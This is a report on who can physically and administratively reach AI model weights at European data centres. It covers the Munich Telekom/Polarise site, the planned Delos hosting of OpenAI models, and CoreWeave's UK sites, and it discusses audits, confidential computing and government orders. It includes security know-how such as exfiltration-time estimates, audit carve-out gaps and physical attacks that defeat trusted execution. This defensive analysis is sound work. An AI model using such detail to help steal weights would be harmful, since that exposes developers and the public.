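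The site filled up within nine months. In November 2026 Telekom announced plans to spend nearly €250 million on Nvidia B300 chips, to double the number of processors and to raise the site's power to 20 megawatts, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reported. Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said the expansion would use up the space in the Tucherpark. Ferri Abolhassan, who runs T-Systems, claimed to have enough demand to fill another six or seven floors, according to Bernhard.

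### Who owns and operates what

T-Systems' product page *Industrial AI Cloud* places the chips in "a Deutsche Telekom data center". This wording is imprecise because Commerz Real and Hines own the building and Polarise leases it.

Accounts of who operates the site mostly agree if you separate the building's infrastructure from the servers. Polarise provides the power supply and other infrastructure up to the rack, and said that Telekom builds its cloud on top of that. Kühn wrote that Telekom operates the AI factory, but he did so while promising data protection, security and availability, which are features of a cloud service. So Polarise operates the data centre and Telekom operates the cloud inside it. Heise's report that Polarise also installs and runs the hardware doesn't fit this division, but Polarise's description of its own job deserves more weight.

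Photographs in Deutsche Telekom's *Media kit Industrial AI Cloud* show Andreas Falkner, whom the caption describes as responsible for the AI factory, opening a rack, and Christian Kotulek, a senior product manager, pulling out a fan. They are slight evidence that Telekom's staff can get into the racks. But the pictures are posed, a product manager probably doesn't normally change fans, and Polarise's technicians might still do routine repairs under contract.

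It is less clear who owns the chips. Abolhassan (2025), in *We are building Europe's most modern AI factory*, wrote that Telekom and T-Systems were investing around one billion euros "together with NVIDIA". Schindera, in *For a sovereign Germany*, called the project a "one-billion-euro partnership". Neither breaks the sum down by partner, so Nvidia may have put in money, given a discount or only sold the chips.

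Telekom or T-Systems most likely owns the first 10,000 chips. Polarise probably did not buy them. It borrowed up to €117 million from the Australian bank Macquarie to fit out the Munich site and expand elsewhere, and planned to buy chips only at later stages, according to Macquarie's *Supporting the buildout of an AI-sovereign Europe*. The trade directory Data Center Map lists both Telekom and Nvidia as tenants in its entry *Polarise AI Hub MUC*. If that is right, Nvidia might keep its own machines in Munich or rent some back from Telekom, but directories are often imprecise about project partners' roles.

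If Telekom's expansion adds another 10,000 chips, nearly €250 million comes to about €25,000 per chip, including its share of the server and cooling. That seems low for B300 systems. The first stage cost about €100,000 per chip, though that included renovating the building. Telekom may be leasing some of the systems, another company may be paying for part of the expansion, or the doubling may not mean a full 10,000 more chips.

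Owning the chips does not in itself give a company custody. A leasing company could own every server in the Tucherpark without having any of the passwords. Its ownership would matter more if Telekom stopped paying and the company repossessed the servers, because the drives might still be inside.

### The five layers in Munich

The table assigns each layer as far as the evidence allows.

| Layer | Who has access | Confidence |
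|---|---|---|
| Building | Polarise, which leases it; Telekom's staff as users | High for Polarise; the guards' employer is unclear |
| Hall or pod | Polarise for power and cooling, Telekom for the servers | Fairly high |
| Hardware | Telekom or T-Systems, perhaps with technicians from Polarise or Nvidia | Low |
| Server administration | T-Systems | High |
| Keys and running model | T-Systems or the customer, depending on the service | Fairly high |

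SAP does not appear in the table because it works on top of these layers. T-Systems provides the infrastructure and the basic cloud platform, and SAP adds its Business Technology Platform, on which customers build and run applications. The two companies call the combination the "Deutschland-Stack" and aim it mainly at public institutions. SAP's engineers don't need to enter the building or log into the underlying servers, but they may well be able to see data inside the applications they run. An authority that buys the whole package therefore has to ask both companies about access.

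T-Systems sells the computing power in three ways, which leave the customer with different amounts of control. As Abolhassan describes them, a customer can:

- rent the chips alone
- rent them together with trained models from T Cloud, Telekom's own cloud platform
- add managed services, in which T-Systems also looks after the system for the customer.

A developer that rented only the chips could load its own model and decide who used it, much as it could if it rented from CoreWeave. For the models offered through T Cloud, T-Systems decides which version runs and when to stop it, and the customer only sends requests.

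Abolhassan told the November press conference that there were 40 models in the factory. Most are probably open models, which anyone can download. If the 40 included a closed American model, its developer would have had to either trust T-Systems with a working copy or keep the key itself, and Telekom would probably have advertised such a deal.

Agile Robots, a Telekom customer that rents computing time in Munich, also helped with construction. It supplied robots to help lay 75 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, and Telekom planned to use one of Agile Robots' models to install the server racks (Schindera, in *AI sovereignty for Germany and Europe*). The risk was small because the halls did not yet hold any customers' data, but if the company's machines return for the expansion, they will work next to servers in use.

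### What Nvidia could reach

Nvidia supplies software for the site as well as chips. Its CUDA-X libraries let other programs use the chips, and Nvidia AI Enterprise is a commercial package for building and running AI models. T-Systems also lists Run:AI, Nvidia's scheduler, which assigns each customer's work to chips (T-Systems' *Ready to scale AI smarter?* (2025)). Telekom has not described any Nvidia login to the servers, and running them does not require one. Nvidia could still have some access through updates, support and licences.

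Updates give Nvidia the deepest access in principle. The driver and the chip's built-in software run with very extensive rights, and T-Systems can't write its own replacements because the chips accept only built-in software that Nvidia has signed. If a hostile or careless Nvidia employee let malicious code into an update, that code could read model weights as they passed through the chip. It would then have to send the weights out over a network that T-Systems controls, where a large transfer to an unknown address should stand out. T-Systems can also decide when to install an update and try it on a few machines first. The risk is real but remote, and every data centre that uses Nvidia's chips shares it, including CoreWeave's.

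Nvidia's staff could also see data in a more ordinary way, by providing support. When T-Systems' engineers can't explain a server failure, they would normally send Nvidia diagnostic logs and perhaps let a specialist watch or take over a session. The logs should not contain model weights, but a copy of the server's memory might. Nvidia or one of its partners may also replace parts under warranty, which raises the same problem with returned drives as in Docklands. It is unclear whether Telekom lets Nvidia's engineers connect remotely, supervises them when they do, or insists on keeping failed drives.

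The scheduler, Run:AI, could also pass information to Nvidia. Companies can install it entirely on their own machines or use a version in which Nvidia hosts the control software. With the hosted version, Nvidia would learn which jobs were running and how many chips they used, but not the model weights. Telekom hasn't published which version it uses, though the hosted one would be a surprising choice given how it markets the site.

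Nvidia could refuse to renew T-Systems' subscription to its AI Enterprise software. T-Systems would then lose support and new versions, and some features that divide a chip between several users would slow down without a valid licence, but the basic driver would keep working. The licences do not let Nvidia read data at the site. Nvidia has publicly denied building kill switches into its chips, and nothing suggests that it could turn off the Munich site from California.

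Withholding is therefore the greater danger, although it would affect the installed chips only gradually. If Nvidia stopped all deliveries and support tomorrow, the chips already in the Tucherpark would probably run much as before for some weeks. After that, T-Systems would have security flaws it could not fix and broken parts it could not replace, and new models might need software it could not get. The expansion would be affected immediately. Telekom had not said in November when the B300 chips would arrive, so Nvidia could deprive the site of about half its planned chips by not sending them.

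For a model developer, theft of the weights is a more serious risk than a supplier withholding parts. A thief can run the model indefinitely, while a lack of parts only interrupts the service, which the developer can move elsewhere. A German factory that depends on the Munich site may well worry more about the interruption.

### What "sovereign" means

In these companies' marketing, "sovereign" can refer to where the data is, who operates the machines, whose law applies, or where the technology comes from. A site can be more sovereign in some of these senses than in others.

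The Munich data centre does best on location. T-Systems promises to process data in a data centre in Germany, and Perplexity planned to use the site to answer German users from machines inside the country. But this promise does not show where the administrators are.

The operator is also German, which seems to matter to customers. Mario Trapp of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, a research institute in Munich, told Germany's trade and investment agency, GTAI, that this "builds trust". There is good reason for that trust, because the people who log into the servers work for a company that German regulators and courts can easily reach, and no American cloud company stands between the customer and the machines. This makes the operator easier to hold accountable, but a German administrator with full rights is still technically as able to copy a file as an American one.

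T-Systems promises processing "in accordance with German and European law", and GTAI's *Giant Data Center Up and Running in Munich* (2026) ties sovereignty to keeping the data under EU jurisdiction. Despite these promises, another country's law could also apply, depending on each company's business abroad.

The claim is weakest on the supply of technology. Abolhassan wrote in 2025 that Europeans "must own the infrastructure and the software platforms" on which companies create, train and run industrial AI. Telekom can meet the infrastructure requirement if it owns the chips. It does not meet the software requirement in Munich, since CUDA-X, AI Enterprise and Run:AI all belong to Nvidia. *Quantum leap in German AI* (2026), published on the portal deutschland.de the day after the opening, asked how independent the site made Germany. The site makes Germany fairly independent in running existing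 machines, but hardly independent at all in replacing or expanding them.

Telekom makes stronger promises for T Cloud Public, its general-purpose cloud. In May 2026 Deutsche Telekom (2026) advertised it as giving public authorities "full control over data and operations" with "no vendor lock-in". The company also cited C5, a catalogue of cloud security criteria from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). These promises can't be assumed to apply to the Munich data centre, which is a different product. A customer who has written software for Nvidia's libraries can move it to another provider's Nvidia chips quite easily, but moving it to another make of chip may take a lot of work.

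"Sovereign" also describes arrangements with much more American technology. Bechtle, a German IT supplier, uses it for a cloud that Thales Germany and Google Cloud plan to make generally available at the end of 2026. They have built both C5 and C3A, a newer BSI framework, into the cloud. A German product page can call a service "sovereign" whether it runs on Google's software or Telekom's, so a buyer has to find out which of the four meanings the seller intends.

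Telekom is trying to reduce its dependence slightly. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, announced in November that the Munich site would in future use chips from Sparxity, a Dresden start-up. dpa's *Deutsche Telekom beteiligt sich an Mistral AI* reported that Telekom has also bought a stake in Mistral AI, a French developer that presents itself as a European alternative to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

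The Mistral stake does little to give Telekom custody of model weights, because a shareholder does not automatically get a copy of a company's weights or a say over who else has one. Mistral also publishes the weights of many of its models, and Telekom could run those in Munich without owning any shares. The stake is more useful as insurance in case American developers stop supplying European customers, since Telekom would have close ties to a company that could keep producing new models. However, Mistral also relies on Nvidia's chips, so the stake would not protect Telekom against losing access to American hardware.

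### OpenAI for Germany

OpenAI for Germany would provide closed American models, whereas Telekom's Munich data centre has American chips but no known closed American model. OpenAI and SAP announced the service on 24 September 2025 for employees of German governments, administrations and research institutions. Delos Cloud would support it using technology from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to OpenAI (2025). SAP (2025) planned to launch it in 2026 and expand Delos's infrastructure to 4,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI models), less than half the number in Munich when it opened.

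There seems to have been no announcement by early December 2026 that the service had launched. Delos itself has made progress, which BTW Media, an outlet that covers internet infrastructure, traced through the company's releases up to July:

- In September 2025 Delos opened an operations centre near Gütersloh.
- In January 2026 it opened another near Leipzig. Its data centres were then "in final preparation".
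- In May 2026 the Staatstheater Stuttgart, a state-run theatre, began a pilot of Microsoft Office 365 and some Azure services.
- In June 2026 Delos signed up 15 companies for its partner programme.

The operations centres are offices where staff run the cloud, so their opening does not show that the 4,000 GPUs are in place. BTW Media describes a product catalogue of Azure services, Office 365, SAP products and other companies' software, but mentions no OpenAI model. Delos therefore had pilot customers for its basic services by the summer. OpenAI's models may be in private testing, but it is safest to assume that they are not yet available.

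### Who would run Delos's servers

Delos owns the infrastructure, runs the platform and licenses the products to customers. Arvato Systems, an IT company in the German media group Bertelsmann, does most of the daily work. Delos Cloud (2024) named Arvato as its partner for operating the platform. Delos expected more than 60 people at the Gütersloh centre and 80 workplaces near Leipzig, with staff on duty around the clock. If OpenAI's models ran on Delos's servers, Arvato's employees, who have German security clearance, would have the administrative logins.

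The lower layers are less clear, because Delos has not published the addresses of its data halls or the names of the buildings' owners. In May 2026 it advertised for a site operations specialist in Eschborn, near Frankfurt (Delos Cloud's *Data Center Site Operations Specialist (f/m/d)* (2026)), so it apparently wants at least some of its own employees working on its data centres. SAP has also said it may expand through colocation providers. In that case, a landlord's guards and emergency engineers would be involved, as they are at Crawley and Docklands.

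Microsoft's role in Delos is very different from its role in its ordinary cloud. Slides on Speaker Deck about Microsoft's products distinguish three arrangements. In the "Sovereign Public Cloud", customers stay in Microsoft's existing European data centres and European staff control access. The "Sovereign Private Cloud" runs at the customer's own location, with or without an outside connection. Delos is a "National Partner Cloud", with isolated infrastructure and a local operator independent of Microsoft. An authority using OpenAI's models through the Sovereign Public Cloud would still rely on Microsoft's administrators, but it should not have to with Delos.

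european.cloud's *Delos Cloud* describes the separation in more detail. Delos's machines stand apart from Microsoft's, Microsoft takes no part in running them, and the BSI monitors and controls the traffic that leaves. Authorities also audit the software updates. The IT services firm adesso, a Delos partner, goes further and claims that control over the data remains "exclusively with German authorities". This can't be quite right, because Delos and Arvato are companies and their employees run the platform.

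### Who would hold OpenAI's weights

Neither OpenAI nor SAP said in the announcement who would hold the weights. They could do it in at least two ways:

1. OpenAI places a working copy on Delos's GPUs in Germany. Arvato's administrators look after the servers.
2. Delos handles the users and their documents but passes each question to OpenAI's or Microsoft's own servers, perhaps elsewhere in Europe.

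The planned 4,000 GPUs are the best evidence for a copy of the model in Germany, since forwarding questions to a model elsewhere takes hardly any. However, SAP described the chips as being for "AI workloads", which could mean its own applications or open models. Delos's isolation also suggests a local copy, because sending every civil servant's question to Microsoft would make little sense after so much effort to keep Microsoft out. A local copy is therefore more likely, though forwarding questions would be quicker to set up and might appeal to partners with little time left in 2026.

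With a local copy, OpenAI would still own the weights, but Delos and Arvato would hold them in practice unless OpenAI kept control of the keys. This would be a big step for OpenAI, which has promised that nobody will access its models without its direct approval. It would presumably have to approve Delos as a host, and perhaps Arvato's staff as well. The announcement didn't name a model, and OpenAI could reduce the risk by sending only a smaller or older one.

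If the separation works as described, Microsoft's engineers would have no standing login. They could still affect the system through updates, as Nvidia can in Munich, but the authorities audit Microsoft's updates first. Auditors can delay an update or reject one that behaves strangely, but they are less likely to find a few malicious lines in a very large amount of code. Microsoft's specialists would also be the obvious people to call about a serious fault, and Delos would have to decide how much to show them.

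OpenAI's staff might have less access at Delos than anywhere else its models run. A developer normally watches for misuse, collects error reports and replaces models remotely. At Delos, outgoing traffic would pass through the BSI's controls, so OpenAI might have to rely on Delos to report misuse and install new versions. The German government would probably welcome this, since OpenAI could not read officials' questions. OpenAI would also get less warning if somebody in Germany tried to copy the weights or remove the model's safeguards.

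### If Microsoft or OpenAI cut off the supply

SAP has prepared for the possibility that Microsoft can't supply Delos. In November 2025, Delos and Microsoft signed an agreement to keep services running if sanctions restricted Microsoft's cloud in Europe, according to SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025). Delos also agreed to cooperate with Bleu, its French counterpart, in a crisis.

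TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running* describes the Microsoft agreement as a memorandum of understanding that gives Delos the legal right to access and use Microsoft's cloud code in an emergency. Such memorandums are often only partly binding, so the strength of this right depends on the exact terms. Delos would also need engineers who could maintain a very large amount of unfamiliar code, though it can reportedly run without updates for a while. Telekom has not announced any comparable right to Nvidia's code.

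The emergency right covers Microsoft's software, with no sign that it extends to OpenAI's models. If OpenAI had to withdraw, the result would depend on where the weights and the key were. If both were on Delos's machines, the model could technically keep running, whether or not the contract still allowed it. If OpenAI held the key, the model would stop the next time a server restarted and needed it. If Delos had been sending requests to servers elsewhere, the service would end as soon as those servers stopped accepting them.

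## Checking access claims and limiting what a building's staff can reach

Nearly all the public information about access at these sites comes from the companies that run them. A model developer can rely less on their word by reading independent audits and by encrypting its weights, so that someone who gets past a guard or steals a password finds little of use. But audit coverage of the European sites is patchy, and even the most advanced encryption does not reliably stop a skilled attacker with physical access to the hardware.

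### What the audits cover

SOC 2 is an American standard under which an accounting firm examines and reports on a company's security controls. A Type I report covers the design of the company's controls on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months, so it is much more useful. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* lists the criteria, including CC6.4 on physical access to sites and equipment, and CC6.5 on removing data from equipment before disposal. To test CC6.4, an auditor might take 25 names from the list of badge holders and check that a manager approved each one. If three people had kept their badges after leaving the company, the auditor should record it even if the overall opinion is favourable, so the report is worth reading beyond the first few pages.

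ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a sound system for managing information security. The certification body reviews the documents, then inspects the site, interviews staff and tests the controls. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year, according to Euro Security's *ISO 27001 certification for data centres*. The certificate doesn't include the results of individual tests. The company decides which of the standard's controls apply to it and records its choices in a statement of applicability, which a customer usually has to ask for.

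The scope of an ISO certificate matters as much as having one. A certificate that Schellman (2025) issued to Equinix is 29 pages long, nearly all of them listing locations. It also covers Smart Hands, Equinix's name for remote hands. A landlord's certificate that left out this service would be much less reassuring to a tenant worried about technicians.

C5, the German catalogue of cloud security criteria, leads to an audit report much like SOC 2, again in two types. The criteria are more detailed and include a group on physical security, and the cloud operator has to disclose where it processes data. (Auditors call the result an attestation, but it has nothing to do with the attestation that chips produce.)

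### How an audit can leave out the front door

A cloud operator that rents its data halls can get a SOC 2 audit without the auditor testing the landlord's controls. Under the carve-out method, the auditor excludes a supplier's services from the description of the operator's system and from the examination, as Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains. The inclusive method covers the supplier's controls but requires the supplier's full cooperation. Schellman, which carries out such audits, gives data-centre hosting as an example of a service that companies may carve out.

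The operator still has to describe what the landlord does and list the controls it expects the landlord to have, which commonly include physical access. Strike Graph's *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls* uses CC6.4 as its example of a requirement that stays in scope while another company does the work.

Suppose CoreWeave's auditor carved Digital Realty out of the audit. The report would include CoreWeave's expectation that Digital Realty restricts entry at Crawley. The auditor would probably check that CoreWeave monitors its landlords, for instance that it reads their audit reports every year, but wouldn't test the entry controls. CoreWeave could therefore get a clean report even if the guards had been letting strangers in for months.

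CoreWeave releases its audit reports only under a non-disclosure agreement, so it isn't publicly known whether its report does this. A carve-out seems likely, because CoreWeave expects its landlords to meet SOC 2 themselves, and customers need the landlord's own report when the operator's report leaves the building out.

A developer should therefore ask for the landlord's report too, and check that it names the right building and covers the right months. Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report for Data Center Services*, for example, is a Type II report that covers 18 named buildings in Germany for the calendar year 2023, so it provides no evidence about Crawley and is out of date for Frankfurt.

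### Who has which certificate

CoreWeave's Trust Center shows badges for SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001, ISO 27017 and ISO 27018. ISO 27017 adds guidance for cloud services and ISO 27018 deals with personal data in public clouds, so neither has much to do with physical access to buildings. There is no C5 badge, which probably matters mainly to German public bodies. CoreWeave says the SOC 2 report covers two products, Bare Metal and the CoreWeave Kubernetes Service, but it is unclear which buildings the auditor visited.

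Digital Realty lists ISO 27001 and SOC 2 for both of its Crawley units, so it makes little difference which one CoreWeave is in. Its pages for the units, *London LGW15* (Unit 1) and *London LGW16* (Unit 2), both list biometric access to the data halls, but neither specifies whether the SOC 2 reports are Type I or Type II. Only the Unit 1 page also lists SOC 3, a short version of a SOC 2 report that a company can publish.

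Docklands is more puzzling because Global Switch advertises ISO 27001 and PCI DSS, the security standard for payment card data, at all its sites, but not SOC 2. It may have a SOC 2 report that it shows only to customers, or CoreWeave may accept a landlord that follows SOC 2 without an auditor's report. CoreWeave asks landlords to "maintain compliance", which is looser than asking for a Type II report. A developer considering Docklands should find out which explanation is correct.

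The PCI DSS certificate is slight evidence that Docklands keeps access records for longer than the one-week minimum in Defra's contract. The standard requires companies to keep door or camera records for sensitive areas for at least three months, but it applies only to areas that matter for card data, and CoreWeave's hall may not be one.

DataVita's DV1 has an award from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes designs for data-centre equipment. The assessors looked at logistics, site access, basic infrastructure and network connections, according to Digitalisation World's *DataVita achieves ‘gold standard’ OCP status*. They were checking that DV1 can take large, dense systems, so "site access" probably refers more to delivering heavy racks than to keeping people out. DV3 could not yet have a Type II report, because it would have no period of operation to test.

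Google Cloud has SOC 2 and C5 reports and an ISO 27001 certificate for its services. Google owns the Waltham Cross data centre, so there is no landlord whose controls an audit could leave out. The site has been open for little more than a year, and it is unclear whether the auditors have added it to the scope of their audits.

Munich has a similar problem with dates, and an auditor's report on T-Systems might also leave out its supplier Polarise, and with it the power, the cooling and possibly control of the doors. Polarise advertises ISO 27001 and EN 50600, a European standard for data-centre facilities, but for the company in general. T-Systems has an EN 50600 certificate too. TÜV NORD CERT's *Certificate* (2026) was issued in the month that the Munich site opened, but it covers T-Systems' data centre in Biere, some 400 kilometres away.

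| Company | Audits or certificates | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001, 27017 and 27018; no C5 badge | Buildings not public |
| Digital Realty | ISO 27001, SOC 2, PCI DSS | Both units at Crawley |
| Global Switch | ISO 27001, PCI DSS; no SOC 2 listed | All sites, including Docklands |
| DataVita | Open Compute award, which is not a security certificate; others unclear | DV1 |
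| Google | SOC 2, ISO 27001, C5 | Google Cloud; Waltham Cross unclear |
| Polarise | ISO 27001, EN 50600 | Munich unclear |
| T-Systems | EN 50600 for Biere; C5 for T Cloud Public | Munich unclear |

Crawley therefore has the best public evidence that its physical access controls have been audited, though a developer would still have to read the audit reports. There is hardly any such evidence for Munich.

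### How long it takes to copy a model

A theft may take very little time, and an audit may find it only afterwards. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up 1 terabyte. Constellation Research's *CoreWeave launches latest Nvidia instances, adds Weights & Biases tools* (2026) reports that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has 2.1 terabytes of memory, 50% more than one with B200s, so the B200 server must have about 1.4 terabytes. One such server in Munich could hold all the weights a thief would want, with roughly 0.4 terabytes left for users' requests.

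Network speeds are in bits, and 1 terabyte is 8 trillion bits. Dividing by the speed gives the shortest possible time to send the weights out of the building:

| Speed of the connection | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds |
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |

Real transfers would be somewhat slower, and at the top speed the thief's storage would have to write 12.5 gigabytes a second. But 100-gigabit connections are not unusual, and Digital Realty sells them between its London campuses. An alarm that takes five minutes to reach an engineer would be too late to stop a transfer over the fastest connection, but would leave plenty of time over the slowest.

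Ordinary use of a language model needs far less capacity. If a server produced 10,000 fragments of text a second, at about four bytes each, it would send out 40 kilobytes a second. At that rate a terabyte would take more than nine months. A developer can therefore set a limit on outgoing traffic that customers never notice and that still makes copying the weights very slow. (Models that produce video need a higher limit.)

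CoreWeave's hardware is well suited to limiting network traffic. Many of the company's servers contain a BlueField-3 processor that filters incoming and outgoing traffic and runs separately from the main operating system, so a limit set there could survive even if an intruder took over the rest of the server. However, CoreWeave's administrators run these processors and could presumably lift the limit. The limit also wouldn't stop someone from carrying data out of the building on a drive.

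### Encryption on disk, in transit and in use

An encrypted drive is useless to a thief without the key, so Google Cloud's *Encryption at rest* treats protecting keys as the main task. CoreWeave's encryption varies by storage product. Customers can hold the keys to its object storage, but it is less clear what encryption applies to the drives inside the servers. The developer can avoid this uncertainty by encrypting the weights itself before sending them. Encryption in transit similarly protects data if someone taps a cable.

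Neither kind helps once the server has decrypted the weights to run them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them at that point. The main processor, made by Intel or AMD, sets up a confidential virtual machine, an area of memory that the server's own operating system and its administrators can't read. The AI chip extends the protection to its own memory. The software company Red Hat (2026) lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations as supporting this, with Rubin to follow. The H200s in Crawley and Docklands are Hopper chips, and the B200s in Munich are Blackwell chips.

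An administrator of such a server could still restart it or delete the encrypted files, but shouldn't be able to copy the weights out of memory. Preventing that copying would remove the most serious power CoreWeave or T-Systems has over a customer's model.

### From a server starting up to the release of a key

A developer in San Francisco can't see whether a server in Docklands really has these protections switched on. Attestation lets it check from a distance before it hands over the key. The details vary, but a typical sequence is:

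1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to storage at the site. The key stays in a system that the developer controls.
2. The server starts. Before the operating system can communicate with the AI chip, the chip verifies that its own built-in software is genuine and that the machine's owner hasn't altered it.
3. The main processor starts the confidential virtual machine and records a digital fingerprint of the software it loads.
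4. The processor and the AI chip each sign a statement about what they are running. The statements include a fresh random number from the checker, so nobody can reuse an old one.
5. A verification service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved values. Nvidia runs one such service, which NVIDIA describes as examining the evidence from both chips together.
6. If everything matches, the developer's key system sends the key to the virtual machine over an encrypted connection. If anything is wrong, it sends nothing.
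7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and loads them into the AI chip's memory.

The check usually happens once, at startup. According to NVIDIA, it adds no delay to individual requests afterwards. But a developer who later becomes suspicious can only refuse to release more keys. It can't take back a key it has already released, so the running copy continues until someone stops it. A cautious developer could make its software request a new key every few hours and shut down if none arrives.

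Who runs the verification service also matters. If the cloud operator runs it, the developer again has to trust the operator. If Nvidia runs it, the developer has to trust Nvidia, though it already trusts Nvidia's chips. The developer can also run the service itself with software such as Trustee, which Red Hat (2026) includes in a package for confidential computing on customers' own servers.

Confidential computing doesn't protect against mistakes in the developer's own software. If the approved program has a flaw that lets users read files, the chip will still correctly confirm that the approved program is running.

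### What happens when the attacker is in the room

Confidential computing is much weaker against people who have physical access to the server. *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that someone with this access could defeat the protections on recent Intel and AMD processors. Two related findings from the same period affected only older hardware, but *TEE.fail* showed that buying newer machines did not solve the problem.

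The attack also affects Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia's system relies on the main processor's confidential virtual machine. The researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack "also breaks GPU attestation", so a developer's key system might approve a server that an attacker controls and send it the key.

The processor makers did not promise a fix. Intel (2025) repeated that it considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, meaning that it never designed the product to resist them. SecurityWeek reports that AMD took the same position. This position is defensible, because nobody can make a chip that resists every attacker with a laboratory, and most customers worry more about remote intruders. But a developer who puts model weights in a rented building also has to worry about people who can open the servers, and the chip makers do not guarantee protection against them.

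The danger to any one server is probably small, because an attacker needs expertise and enough time alone with the machine. A landlord's technician who reseats a cable under escort has neither. A skilled insider who regularly repairs servers unsupervised is a more realistic worry.

Confidential computing is most useful against CoreWeave's or T-Systems' remote administrators, and disk encryption limits what a technician gains by stealing a drive. To stop a determined expert with physical access to a running server, a developer still depends on locked cabinets, escorts and alarms. Good encryption reduces but doesn't remove the need to trust the building's staff, so audits of physical access remain important.

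### What is available at each site

Developers can use a chip's confidential computing feature only if the cloud operator enables and supports it. CoreWeave lists the feature for Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 but seems to advertise it for no other product. Its security documentation from July and September 2026 covers encryption on disk and in transit but does not mention confidential computing. None of the infrastructure release notes it published between January 2025 and September 2026 announces such a service. CoreWeave was also still developing a system that uses hardware attestation to check its machines, starting with their built-in software.

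CoreWeave could have a private arrangement to offer confidential computing to a large customer, even without an announcement. Its normal service runs directly on the hardware, without virtual machines, so it would have to add a layer of them. This is possible, because Red Hat's package does it on similar systems. But a developer should assume that confidential computing is not available at Crawley or Docklands until CoreWeave confirms that it is.

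Lanarkshire might be better protected if it gets newer chips. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the Vera Rubin generation extends the protection to a whole rack of 72 chips with little loss of speed, which would suit models too big for one server. But in September 2026 CoreWeave offered Vera Rubin racks in only one American zone and only to some customers.

CoreWeave employees have no standing access to customers' Kubernetes environments and have to request it each time. With *Support Access Management*, which CoreWeave introduced in March 2026, the customer approves or denies each request, and approval expires after eight hours. This is a useful limit on routine support, but it is a weaker control than confidential computing because CoreWeave also runs the system that enforces it. Confidential computing is supposed to work even if an administrator ignores the rules.

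Google Cloud sells confidential virtual machines on ordinary processors and also supports Nvidia's version. Google Cloud's *Encrypt GPU workload data in use with Confidential GKE Nodes* lists the Nvidia option as available only in certain zones and on certain machine types, and it is unclear whether London has a supported zone. If Epoch AI is right that Waltham Cross uses Google's own TPUs, Nvidia's protection does not apply there. Google has a comparable system for TPUs, Private AI Compute, but announced it as a way to protect users' data from Google's staff. If the system were used for Gemini's weights, Google would hold the key to a system meant to keep Google out, so its internal approval rules matter more.

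Both the B200s and the RTX PRO chips in Munich support confidential computing. It is unclear whether T-Systems offers it there, or would let a customer's own key system check the servers. This may be the most important technical question for a customer who rents only the chips, because T-Systems' administrators otherwise have full access to the machines.

### What the developers have committed to

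Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published policies that tie security to how dangerous a model could be. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter protections, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4. They included limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, so that copying the weights out would take longer. Anthropic designed ASL-3 mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim that it would stop the most capable governments or every sophisticated insider.

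OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires stronger security for models that reach a "High" level of capability. OpenAI's 2024 paper on secure infrastructure more specifically proposes keeping weights encrypted until they reach the AI chip, but as something for the industry to work on. Google's equivalent is its Frontier Safety Framework, to which it added measures against insiders in April 2026.

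All three companies also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Its security chapter applies to the most capable models and asks signatories to protect unreleased weights against theft, including by insiders. The measures include keeping a register of where the weights are, encrypting them in storage and in transit, and using confidential computing where feasible. A signatory can choose other measures if they are equally effective. The code covers models that a company sells in the EU, so it would probably apply to the weights of those models even if some copies were in Britain.

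None of these documents directly binds CoreWeave, Digital Realty, Global Switch or T-Systems. A policy commits the company that adopts it, and a host has to follow the same rules only if its contract includes them. The version of Anthropic's policy in force in May 2025 came closest to covering hosts. It required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in another company's environment. This made Anthropic responsible for what happened at its hosts but let it decide how to control them. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

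Google's standard terms for its disconnected cloud are a better example of a commitment that binds the host, since they require customers to secure the rooms and track the machines that hold Google's models. OpenAI may well have similar terms with its suppliers. CoreWeave names both OpenAI and Google as customers and has presumably accepted security conditions from them, but these conditions aren't public and may not extend to CoreWeave's landlords. If they don't, the buildings' guards and repair technicians may work under rules that the model developer has never seen.

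### Terms a developer should demand

A developer that rents servers in one of these buildings should ask for at least the following. The developer may not have a contract with the landlord, so the cloud operator would have to pass on the terms that concern the building.

- Current SOC 2 Type II reports for both the cloud operator and the landlord, naming the building and including any failures the auditors found.
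- No access to the hardware for the landlord's technicians or outside engineers without the operator's approval for that job and an escort. Emergencies are an exception, but the developer gets a report within a day.
- The developer's approval for each administrator login to its servers, expiring after a few hours.
- Confidential computing on the exact chips in the contract, with the keys in a system that the developer runs.
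- A limit on outgoing traffic, with alarms that go to the developer as well as the operator.
- Destruction of failed drives on site, with a record of each serial number.
- Door logs and video kept for at least three months, with copies that the landlord can't alter.
- Notice before the landlord, its owner or the company servicing the hardware changes, and the right to delete the weights and leave without penalty.

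## Which governments can order access at each site

None of the contract terms a developer might negotiate will override a lawful government order. A court or a minister can make a company use the access it already has, and may forbid it to tell anyone. To work out which governments can do this at a particular site:

1. Find out who holds the data or the machine. This is usually the company that administers the servers.
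2. Ask which states can command that company. A state can normally command a company that has its legal seat, staff or equipment there, and sometimes one that only does a lot of business there.
3. Ask what the order can reach. A power to obtain customers' files may not cover a company's own files, and a company can't hand over something it has no means of getting.

Digital Realty, the landlord at Crawley, is a Texas company with a building in England, so both American and British courts can issue orders to it. Either could probably obtain its camera footage, but neither could get model weights from Digital Realty, because it has no login to CoreWeave's servers.

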